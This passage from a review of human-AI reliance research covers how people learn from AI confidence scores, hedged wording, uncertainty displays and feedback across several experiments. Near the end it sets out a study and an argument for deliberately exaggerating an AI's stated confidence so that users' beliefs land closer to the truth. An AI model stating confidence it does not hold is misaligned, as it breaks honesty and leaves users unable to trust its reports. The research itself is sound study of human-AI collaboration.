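All four groups improved, but correcting a bias was only part of what they learned. A person who took the AI's confidence at face value would judge an answer right if the AI showed more than 50%, judge it wrong if the AI showed less, and guess at random at exactly 50%. She would be correct in 97% of rounds with the standard AI, 75% with the overconfident or underconfident one, and 3% with the reversed one. Participants started well below these rates with every AI except the reversed one, so at first they were making little use of the AI's confidence. The group with the standard AI had no overall bias to correct and still improved by 24 points, compared with 26 points for the group with the underconfident AI and 32 for the group with the overconfident one.

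By the end, though, people were clearly not taking biased confidence at face value. The groups with the overconfident and underconfident AIs both scored higher than 83%, the most that someone who took the confidence at face value could get, even if they always guessed well at 50%. People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten, while the share of its right answers they accepted rose from about 72% to 92%. They became more selective, whereas the warning in the city experiment mostly made people more reluctant to accept the AI's answers.

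### How the correction works

Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence into a perceived accuracy. The translation uses log odds. The log odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. If the AI shows confidence $c$ and a person thinks its chance of being right is $v$, the model assumes a straight line:

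$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The intercept $b$ is the person's baseline trust, and raising it makes every answer seem more likely to be right. The slope $w$ is her sensitivity to the AI's confidence. Someone with $b=0$ and $w=1$ takes the stated confidence at face value, someone with $w=0$ ignores it, and someone with a negative $w$ treats high confidence as a bad sign.

Participants began with an estimated average intercept of 0.60 and an average slope of 0.69. When the AI showed 50%, its log odds were 0, so the average person's log odds equaled the intercept, 0.60, which is a probability of 65%. When it showed 90%, they were 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, or 89%. By the same formula, the average person treated 10% as 29%. The average person therefore trusted low-confidence answers too much and responded too little to differences between confidence values. The estimated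 spread in starting slopes is so large that about a third of people would have begun with a slope of zero or less.

After every round, whether the AI was right or wrong, the person compares the outcome $g$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) with what she expected. The difference $\delta = g - v$ is called the prediction error. Both parameters then move in proportion to it:

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,\delta \qquad\qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,\delta\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

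The learning rates $\alpha_b$ (for the intercept) and $\alpha_w$ (for the slope) lie between 0 and 1. Each person has one pair of rates for rounds in which the AI was right and another for rounds in which it was wrong. In the overconfident group, the intercept rate averaged 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one, and the slope rate averaged 0.05 after a wrong answer and 0.55 after a right one.

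Suppose the overconfident AI shows 70% confidence and is wrong. The person had interpreted "70%" as a 77% chance of being right, so her prediction error is −0.77. Her intercept falls by 0.46 × 0.77, from 0.60 to 0.25, and her slope falls from 0.69 to 0.66. In the next round the AI shows 90% and is right. She had given this an 84% chance, so the error is only 0.16, but the slope has a high learning rate and rises to 0.85. The intercept rises slightly, to 0.29.

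| Confidence shown | Heard at the start as | After a wrong answer at 70% | After a right answer at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 56% | 57% |
| 70% | 77% | 69% | 73% |
| 90% | 89% | 84% | 90% |

The wrong answer reduced the user's trust in the AI at every level of stated confidence. The right answer restored it at the top of the scale but barely changed it at 50%. Over many rounds, this can lead a person to reject the AI's doubtful answers without rejecting its good ones.

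### How much of this was correction

By round 50, the average intercept was −1.9 with the overconfident AI and 2.5 with the underconfident one. Li and Steyvers read these changes as people learning to compensate for each bias. But the slopes had also grown, from about 0.6 to about 2.8, and a person's cut-off depends on both numbers. She thinks an answer is more likely right than wrong when its log odds exceed $-b/w$. The group averages imply roughly these cut-offs:

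| AI | Cut-off at the start | Cut-off at the end | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30% | 48% | 50% |
| Overconfident | 30% | 66% | 75% |
| Underconfident | 30% | 29% | 25% |

People with the overconfident AI corrected for its bias by more than doubling their cut-off. People with the underconfident AI hardly moved theirs, because they already trusted hesitant answers, which happened to suit an AI that understated its accuracy. They improved by applying the same cut-off more consistently. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can correct for overconfidence than that they can correct for underconfidence.

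The model also can't separate what people believed from how consistently they acted on it. It treats each judgment as a random draw, so in the model, someone who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right accepts such answers 70% of the time. But a person who wants to win the most money should accept all of them, and the model would then wrongly estimate that this person was nearly certain. The finding that people heard "50%" as 65% strictly means that they accepted about 65% of the answers at that level. On average, the model's predictions matched people's decisions in 75% of rounds.

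Li and Steyvers also argue that people learn most from the most informative errors. They say people in the overconfident group lost trust quickly when they saw confident mistakes. Yet only about one in 70 of this AI's wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more, and most had one near 50%. At 50% the log odds are zero, so the slope can't change whatever the learning rate is. The very low learning rate for the slope after wrong answers (0.05) may therefore come partly from the design of the experiment rather than from any strategy people used.

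### The reversed signal

With the reversed AI, high confidence meant that an answer was probably wrong. Participants' average accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but the researchers classed 44% of them as non-learners because they were correct in no more than 60% of the last twenty rounds. Less than 15% were non-learners in each of the other conditions. If the non-learners with the reversed AI were guessing by the end, the rest must have averaged about 84%, nearly as high as the average with the other AIs.

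Even the non-learners stopped treating high confidence as a good sign (their average slope fell to 0.01), but they never started treating it as a bad one. For a user of a real system, ignoring a reversed signal would already prevent the worst losses.

The two groups also had very different learning rates. After a wrong answer from the AI, the slope rate was 0.50 for learners and 0.015 for non-learners. These rates don't explain why the groups differed, because the researchers had sorted people by how much they learned, and fitting a learning model will naturally give higher rates for people who learned more. It is still not known why some people noticed the reversal and others missed it.

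### Why a real system is harder to learn from

The simulated AI's confidence was biased, but it separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. An ideal observer who knew the pattern could tell them apart 97% of the time, and the AI's AUC works out to more than 0.99. Most published AUCs for language models on factual questions are between 0.70 and 0.85. If the dot-counting AI had an AUC in that range, and its confidence otherwise followed the same kind of distribution, the ideal observer would be correct only 64% to 77% of the time, well below what participants in the experiment achieved.

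None of the four AIs was calibrated. When the standard AI showed 60% confidence, it was right about 96% of the time, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 25 points. The overconfident AI was right about 99% of the time when it showed 80% or more. It was overconfident only around 50% and 60%, where its answers were nearly always wrong. A language model that is right 70% of the time when it states 90% poses a different problem, because the user can't find a cut-off above which all its answers are reliable.

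Poor discrimination also makes feedback less informative. Suppose a user wants to know whether an AI is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence, or only 80%. She checks 50 of these answers and will judge the confidence accurate if at most seven are wrong. If the true figure is 80%, she will still judge it accurate 19% of the time. If the true figure is 90%, she will wrongly conclude that the AI is overconfident 12% of the time. Fifty checked answers were plenty in the dot game, but here they leave her in some doubt about a single confidence value, and she would need to repeat the check for the others.

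An experiment with less clear-cut advisers found almost no correction. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022), 60 people watched two fictional advisers sort pictures for 120 rounds. The advisers marked their confidence on a slider, and then the right answer appeared. Every 30 rounds, a summary showed how many answers each adviser had got right and how confident each had been on average. The participants then placed 60 bets without seeing the pictures or getting any feedback. The advisers disagreed each time, so participants had to choose whom to follow.

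In one pairing, both advisers were equally accurate but one was overconfident by about 15 points. A participant who had corrected for this would have followed the calibrated adviser unless the overconfident one was more than 15 points surer. On average, participants followed whichever adviser was surer. When the second adviser was underconfident instead, they should have made a 15-point allowance in that adviser's favour, but they made one of about 4 points against that adviser. They did notice when one adviser was right more often, and made an allowance of about 13 points, close to the ideal 15.

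Stanciu and Fiser point out that correcting a constant bias should have been easy. Several features of their task may have made it harder than the dot game. The sliders had words instead of numbers, participants had to keep track of two advisers, and they watched the outcomes without making judgments of their own. They also believed the advisers were people. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these features mattered. But people can evidently miss a constant bias even when they have feedback and plenty of examples.

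### How fast people revise their view of an AI

Evidence from more realistic tasks suggests that people revise their opinion of an AI slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures. The AI was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks. After each answer, participants learned whether it was right and estimated the chance that the next answer would be right.

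The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence. If a person starts with the belief $p_0$ and holds it as firmly as if she had already seen $S$ answers, then after $c$ right and $f$ wrong answers she should believe

$$p = \frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

For example, with $p_0$ = 70% and $S$ = 10, one wrong answer should lower her estimate to 7/11, or 64%. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as the rule required.

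This average was misleading. In *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), the same researchers found that 67% of the estimates didn't change after feedback, while the rest moved by close to the Bayesian amount. In some of the unchanged cases, people may have shifted their view slightly without bothering to move the slider. But the people who never changed an estimate in all 30 rounds ended each task an average of about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 for everyone else.

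What people learned on one task also affected the next. People who finished a task with an estimate of the AI's general accuracy 10 points higher started the next one with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy was completely different. They were not estimating what the AI's stated confidence meant, but a learned correction for overconfidence might carry over in the same way, even to easy questions, where it would often do harm.

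### Five conversations with a chatbot

The dot game gave people feedback within a second. Jones and colleagues tested what happens without it. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence, then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot (based on GPT-4.5) that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people ended the fifth conversation with the chatbot's answer.

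| Final question | Feedback | Chatbot always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant was sure about, and right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| One the participant was sure about, and right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

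Experiment 3 is the best test because the researchers assigned feedback at random. The chatbot's record made a large difference when people received feedback, but no significant difference when they didn't. The same happened when the chatbot displayed an answer with no conversation, so a persuasive conversation was not what stopped people without feedback from learning. In that condition, people with feedback switched to the displayed answer 25% of the time if earlier answers had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

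In the last conversation of Experiment 3, the chatbot argued for a wrong answer, whatever its earlier record. People who had learned from feedback that it was reliable abandoned a right answer 67% of the time, although they had initially held that answer with 95% confidence on average. People who got no feedback did so 38% of the time. Feedback protected people from a chatbot that was always wrong, but it made them more likely to accept a rare error from one that had always been right.

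People's deference to the AI was still reasonable. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and they had just learned from feedback that they had made two such mistakes themselves. Users can judge from an AI's good record how far to trust it in general, but not whether a particular answer is wrong. For that, they need a signal specific to the answer, such as lower stated confidence when the AI is wrong.

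Experiment 4 compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers, and participants always received feedback. The AI persuaded people 90% of the time after four right answers and 55% after a mixed record. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect an AI to behave more consistently than a person. The human advisers may also have explained even their right answers too weakly to earn much credit for them. In either case, findings about human advisers may understate how much people learn from an AI's record when they can see it.

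### What people go by when nobody tells them

People without feedback can still judge an adviser by comparing the adviser's answers with their own. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found that people could learn how accurate and how well calibrated human advisers were without being shown the right answers. If a person's own answers, especially her confident ones, are usually right, an adviser who agrees with them is probably good.

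Jones and colleagues designed their experiments to remove this clue. For each participant, they picked two questions she had answered confidently and correctly, and two she had answered confidently but wrongly. The chatbot that was always right agreed with her on the first pair and disagreed on the second, and the one that was always wrong did the reverse. Either way, she saw two agreements and two disagreements on questions she felt sure about, so she could tell which chatbot she had only from the quality of its arguments.

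The arguments did reveal something. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, people without feedback accepted true answers that they had initially disagreed with 81% of the time and false ones 48% of the time. But they didn't carry this resistance over into general distrust. Even among people who had feedback, judgment and behaviour could come apart. In Experiment 1, participants rated the chatbot that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and then followed it 61% of the time on a question they were unsure about. (Because they were so unsure, about 40% would have been expected to switch by chance.)

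Outside such experiments, agreement is probably a better guide to an AI's accuracy, though still a risky one. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked people to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again, with help from an AI. In the first 20 predictions, which most people felt sure about, the AI agreed with the majority 40%, 70% or 100% of the time. When people had no information about the AI's performance, they later relied on it more if it had agreed with them more often. People who judge an AI this way will rely more on one that shares their mistakes than on one that could correct them. When the researchers disclosed the AI's overall accuracy on those predictions, people mostly went by that instead.

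Agreement is even less useful for detecting biased confidence, which few people noticed in the city experiment.

### Whether users can be left to correct the bias

The chatbot experiments varied how often the AI was right but not its stated confidence, so they can't directly show whether people fail to correct biased confidence when they lack feedback. The dot game did vary stated confidence, but every participant got feedback. Together, the two studies support the narrower conclusion that people can correct an AI's overconfidence when its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones very well and they learn the truth after every answer. The studies give little reason to expect people to learn this without feedback. If people can't tell a chatbot that is always wrong from one that is always right, they are unlikely to detect a ten-point bias. To test this properly, researchers could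 rerun the dot game with an AI whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only as well as a real AI's does, and give feedback to only half the participants.

Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can learn to recalibrate an AI's confidence, designers could accept worse calibration without reducing people's performance, and concentrate on other goals such as accuracy. Their results support this only for a stable system that someone uses often and can check quickly. Even then, users make more mistakes while they are learning, and they may have to start again when the model changes. For example, users who rightly learned to discount GPT-4o's confidence would misjudge o3, which is often underconfident, if they kept doing so.

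Users can check some answers quickly, and Biswas and colleagues mention running computer code and comparing facts against cited sources. But people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't already know, and it can then be hard to tell whether the answers were good. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, that a job application can fail for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's help, and that many historical or personal questions never get a definite answer. Lu and Yin add that acting on advice can hide the evidence of whether it was right. For example, a college that follows an AI's recommendation to reject an applicant never finds out how that student would have done.

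## Chatbots that say how sure they are

In most of the experiments so far, the AI's confidence appeared as a number or a label beside the answer. A chatbot usually writes a few sentences of explanation instead, so people who can't check the answer have to judge from the wording how likely it is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues found that the internal confidence of three language models separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the models' explanations did little better than chance at telling them apart.

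### What the explanations leave out

The models are now old: GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered short-answer trivia questions. For the exam questions, internal confidence was the probability the model gave its chosen letter, relative to the other three. For the trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

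| Model | AUC, internal confidence | AUC, readers' estimates | ECE, internal confidence | ECE, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 10 points | 26 points |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 15 points | 29 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 14 points | 17 points |

Readers' errors on the exam questions came mainly from overestimating the models' accuracy. The choice of questions probably exaggerates this, because the researchers spread them evenly over the levels of internal confidence, which made them harder than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of them right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions from which they came, so someone who expected ordinary accuracy would have guessed too high. But the models' AUCs were similar or higher on the full sets (0.78, 0.73 and 0.85), so the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so much worse at telling right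 answers from wrong ones. Knowing the subject didn't seem to help. Readers of GPT-3.5's explanations who rated their own knowledge highly had an AUC of 0.60, against 0.58 for the rest.

Chatbots also seldom express doubt unprompted. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 exam questions to nine models from 2023. When the prompt didn't mention confidence, only 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. In a separate test, people relied on plain statements 86% of the time, almost as often as on emphatically confident ones (89%).

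### How people read particular phrases

In that test, 25 people saw questions about the capitals of countries, along with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…". They chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up later. The researchers picked little-known capitals, so participants had almost nothing but the phrase to base their choice on.

| Opening words | Share of people who relied on the AI |
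|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's…" | 4% |
| "I believe it's…" | 64% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's…" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's…" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's…" | 88% |
| "With pretty high certainty it's…" | 92% |

These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. "I'm fairly sure" scored 68% because 17 of the 25 participants would have relied on it, not because anyone took it to mean a 68% chance. Each participant counts for 4 points, so small differences, such as the one between "I am sure it's" (84%) and "I'm sure it's" (88%), mean little.

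People relied on confident phrases about nine times as often as doubtful ones, but the models' confident answers were less than twice as likely to be right. When Zhou and colleagues used 48 other prompts to draw out the models' reasoning, their certainty or both, answers with confident phrases were right 53% of the time and answers with doubtful phrases 32% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 25%. Anyone choosing between two actions must switch from one to the other at some level of confidence, so a sharp difference in reliance isn't a mistake in itself, but it is dangerous here because 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

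That figure probably overstates how often a model is wrong when it sounds sure of its own accord. Several of the prompts told the models outright to use "expressions of certainty", and a model that obeyed would have sounded sure whatever its internal confidence. (As for why models sound sure without such instructions, Zhou and colleagues found that human raters tend to reject hedged answers but don't favour emphatic ones over plain ones.)

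In a further experiment, people played 50 rounds with feedback. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking the answer up. One group's AI used confident phrases only for right answers and doubtful phrases only for wrong ones, and that group chose correctly 97% of the time. For two other groups, the AI's phrases were misleading five times in the first 20 rounds and always accurate after that. In those later rounds, people who had seen five confident wrong answers chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 98% for people who had seen five doubtful right answers.

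In the betting game described in an earlier section, losses were almost equal after these two kinds of bad answer. The scoring may explain why the two studies' results differ. People who had seen hesitant right answers could keep looking up hesitant answers, which was still the correct choice, while people who had grown wary of confident answers missed a point each time they looked one up. The groups were also small, at 25 people each. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude those who weren't trying, which may also have excluded some of the people most misled by the confident errors.

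### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues also had each model write nine versions of its explanations, combining three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the confidence phrase. Another 179 people saw one version of the explanation for each question.

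More confident wording raised people's estimates, as expected, but so did length. Long explanations made people surer than short ones, and short ones made them surer than no explanation at all. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the shortest. (Both figures are below those for ordinary explanations, probably because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so it often pointed the wrong way.)

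Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers process explanations shallowly and take length as a sign of quality. This agrees with *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources that people could check, by contrast, reduced their reliance on wrong answers.

The hedged versions sometimes changed the content as well as the tone. On a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the model correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. Its short hedged explanation gave a bad reason to doubt this and ended by naming a different option as correct. Some of the effect of "I'm not sure" may therefore come from the arguments that followed it.

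### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If a model's wording followed its internal confidence $p$, readers should get back some of the missing information. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with a simple rule:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{“I am not sure”} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{“I am somewhat sure”} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{“I am sure”} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

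For GPT-3.5, the cut-offs $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ were 65% and 75%. With matched wording, readers' AUC rose to 0.69 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and to 0.65 for PaLM 2. The three stock phrases closed between a third and two thirds of the gap between the readers and the models. Readers' ECE also fell by 5 to 11 points.

However, the participants didn't use a chatbot that worked this way. They saw wording unrelated to the model's confidence, and the researchers later kept only the ratings (about one in three) where the wording happened to fit the rule. The result therefore shows how people read a single well-chosen phrase. Over weeks of use, people might learn to give such phrases more weight, or they might stop noticing a hedge that appears in a large share of answers.

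The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on these same ratings, which inflates the method's results. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5's readers was 0.65, still better than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

### Whether doubt leads to better decisions

Participants' estimates improved, but their answers to the exam questions didn't. They saw the model's answer before choosing their own, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. With GPT-3.5, participants got 51% of the questions right and the model got 52%. Keeping only the responses with matched wording did not raise participants' accuracy.

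The participants had no better source. People without specialist knowledge get about 35% of such questions right, and the models' internal confidence was seldom that low. A model that said "I'm not sure" might still have a 50% chance of being right, which was better than the participant's own guess. When participants overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Recognising a doubtful answer would have been useful if they could have looked up the question or asked an expert, but the task allowed neither.

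Hedging did improve people's answers in another experiment. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without responses from a fictional search engine built on a language model. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but…", made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. Their answers became more accurate, which *I'm Not Sure, But…* links to less over-reliance. People who rejected the system's answer still needed a better one, from their own knowledge or another source.

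Impersonal hedges, such as "there is an uncertainty, but…", worked less well, according to a summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). "I'm not sure" can refer only to the system's own uncertainty, but readers may take an impersonal hedge to mean that the medical evidence is unclear, which is no reason to trust this system less than any other source.

The capital-city test found no such difference. Only 4% of people relied on "It's not entirely clear, maybe it's…", the same share as for "I'm not sure, maybe it's…". But both phrases contained "maybe", which alone could have discouraged people from relying on them. Participants also never saw the answer that followed, whereas in the medical experiment a full and plausible answer could outweigh a weak hedge.

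### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A hedge applies to the whole answer, but a long answer can be right on one point and wrong on another. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show users which parts of an answer are uncertain. Each of their 192 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four of them. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

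One group saw the answer with no measure of uncertainty. Another saw the answer with a single overall percentage, which the researchers got by prompting the model. A third group saw a diagram of the model's reasoning, with arguments for and against the main claim and a percentage for each. The last group saw the answer with the model's low-probability words highlighted in red, with darker red for lower probabilities.

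| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| One percentage | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning diagram | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Marked words | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |

Marking doubtful words made people agree with the AI more, not less. Overall agreement rose from 67% to 73%. It rose by about 6 points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so accuracy stayed the same. On a yes-or-no question, someone who rejects a wrong answer automatically gives the right one. If the AI is right a share $r$ of the time and agreement rises by the same amount $\Delta$ on right and wrong answers, accuracy changes by

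$$r\Delta - (1-r)\Delta = (2r-1)\,\Delta$$

The change in people's accuracy is zero when $r$ is one half, as it was here. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, the same rise in agreement would have added about 3.5 points to their accuracy. Higher agreement therefore does harm only if the AI is wrong more often than right, or if people become more willing to accept its wrong answers than its right ones.

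Villavicencio and colleagues think marked words reassure people about the rest of the text, which may look verified if only a few words are red. The marks can also mislead because they reflect the model's choice of words. A model may split probability between two synonyms that express the same fact, or it may repeat a common error with every word highly probable. Some participants found the marks useful for deciding what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

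The reasoning diagram didn't change agreement, but it reduced outside checking. People opened links on 32% of the questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Elsewhere the paper gives click rates of 12% and 20% for the same group, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Participants may have felt that reading the diagram was a form of checking, because it laid out the arguments as well as the doubts.

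The checking that remained was better targeted. People shown the diagram searched the web on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. In the group not shown the AI's uncertainty, checking didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The diagram seems to have carried some useful information, but it didn't help people answer more questions correctly. One participant who reported checking carefully and being very confident got half the questions right.

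The three displays differed in design and in how they estimated uncertainty, as well as in level of detail, so the experiment can't show that detail itself caused these effects. The researchers argue that this reflects real systems, where each level of detail requires its own method. Across all measures, they made about 30 comparisons between the displays and the group without uncertainty. Six were significant, and one or two would be expected by chance alone. The rise in agreement with marked words was only just significant, and the result needs to be replicated before designers act on it.

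### Lower trust without more editing

Another approach is to show which of an answer's claims the sources support. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, which was tried with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. The system splits a chatbot's answers into separate claims and matches them with claims in the scientific papers behind the answers. It marks claims with no match and lists relevant findings the chatbot left out. It doesn't display the model's confidence, but it gives users similar reasons to doubt parts of an answer.

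Participants edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about plans for exploring Mars. They could question a chatbot about four papers on the subject. For one draft they used PaperTrail, and for the other an ordinary interface that linked the chatbot's sentences to passages in the papers. They trusted the chatbot less with PaperTrail (3.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2), but they edited the drafts about as much with either interface.

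Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft people left alone:

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of words added, deleted or replaced}}{\text{number of words in the longer version}}$$

The count ignores common words such as "the". Average reliance was 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, so people changed roughly a quarter of the text either way.

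The researchers call this a gap between trust and behaviour. The most convincing explanation they offer is time pressure. They had told participants to aim for about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. More than half mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote that it had led them to rely more on the AI and check less. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use than the ordinary interface.

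But the measure may not capture the behaviour that lower trust should change. PaperTrail marked the chatbot's answers, while the measure counted changes to a draft participants received at the start. Someone who distrusted the chatbot might have copied less from its answers into the draft and so changed fewer words, which the measure would have counted as more reliance on AI. The measure also treats factual corrections and stylistic edits alike. And with 26 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in editing.

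### Two AIs with two confidence scores

The people in these experiments had little knowledge of their own or little time to use it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) instead studied quiz players with years of competitive experience. In two tournaments, 23 players formed teams and worked with 16 AI systems built on various language models. For each of 1,440 decisions, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two of the AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

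During the collaboration, the teams' accuracy rose from 43% to 82%, slightly above the 78% they would have reached by always picking the better of the two AI answers. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have, and failed to adopt a right one in 3.9%.

Gor and colleagues found that the AIs' confidence scores only weakly predicted whether a team switched answers. One of the researchers, an experienced player, also watched recordings and noted the reasons teams gave. The most common were that two AIs agreed or that the team used its own knowledge. Teams cited confidence in about 2% of the cases where they revised their answer.

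When teams did choose by confidence, they were right only about half the time. The paper presents this as evidence that, when answers conflict, confidence picks the right one about as often as chance would. The appendix puts the figure at 54.5%, which works out to 6 right choices out of 11. A sample this small can't show whether the confidence scores are useless or quite informative. Confidence may also have swayed teams that didn't mention it.

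Comparing confidence scores from different systems is still likely to cause problems. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Suppose the first system is right 60% of the time when it states 93%, and the second is right 85% of the time when it states 87%. A team that follows the higher number will pick the less reliable answer, even if each system ranks its own answers well. Gor and colleagues recommend putting the scores of different systems on a common scale.

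Explanations seemed to matter more than confidence scores. In one round, an AI backed a team's own answer with 95% confidence while another gave a different answer with 80%. The players switched to the less confident AI's answer because it cited the text of the question, and that answer was right. Explanations that cited specific clues helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Players were also drawn to quotations and to wording that resembled the question, but the best signs of a right answer were that its explanation was coherent and showed an understanding of the question.

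As in Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiment, an AI's agreement strongly influenced people, sometimes for the worse. In 20 of the 31 cases where one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team kept its wrong answer.

### Why stated confidence matters more in some experiments

Phrases strongly influenced people in the capital-city test, while scores had little effect in the quiz. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the experiments gave people very different amounts of other information. Participants in the capital-city test saw only an opening phrase. The quiz players had expert knowledge, teammates, two AI answers and two explanations, any of which could influence them more than a score. The scores also varied naturally, so a high score may often have come with an easy question or a good explanation.

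The researchers' choice of comparison also matters. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw a percentage agreed with the AI about as often as people who saw none (66% and 67%). The percentages could still have influenced them, because the average stays the same if high percentages raise agreement as much as low ones reduce it. The city-photograph experiment avoided this problem by comparing higher with lower confidence.

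People's reported trust also doesn't reliably predict what they will do. With PaperTrail, trust fell but editing stayed the same. With the reasoning diagram, users' confidence in the AI's answers stayed about the same but outside checking fell. A designer who only asked users how much they trusted the system would have expected more caution with PaperTrail and no change with the diagram.

The evidence conflicts most directly on whether marking uncertain words helps. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which highlighting uncertain text helped people catch errors or reduced their reliance on wrong answers, though they often took longer. In the medical experiment, similar marks increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. The quality of the marks may explain the difference, since highlighting can direct people's attention to errors only if the errors are in the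 highlighted words. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the model's word probabilities without calibrating them or selecting answers for which they worked well.

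## Adjusting stated confidence to suit the listener

If people misjudge an AI's confidence in a predictable way, its designers could adjust the confidence it states to cancel out the error. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a formula that exaggerated an AI's confidence. People who saw the exaggerated confidence gave more accurate answers than people who saw the original. The most likely reason is that people otherwise relied too little on an AI that was much better at the task than they were, so the result doesn't extend to every AI or every user. Later research keeps the stated confidence accurate and instead accounts for how sure the user already is.

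The argument for exaggeration is that stated confidence should give the user an accurate belief and help her decide well, and an accurate number is only a means to that. If she treats "80%" as 65%, showing her 90% may bring her belief closer to the truth than showing her 80% would. The formula also leaves the AI's answers and the order of its confidence values unchanged, so she can still tell its stronger answers from its weaker ones.

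### A formula based on how people take advice

Participants answered two-choice questions by moving a pointer along a scale, with one answer at each end and "unsure" in the middle. They then saw the AI's advice as a mark on the same scale and could move their pointer again. The researchers used four tasks of 32 questions each: dating paintings, recognising American cities in photographs, detecting sarcasm in online comments, and guessing someone's income level from census data. The advice attributed to the AI was the average response of an earlier group of people. Participants did not learn during the experiment whether any answer was right.

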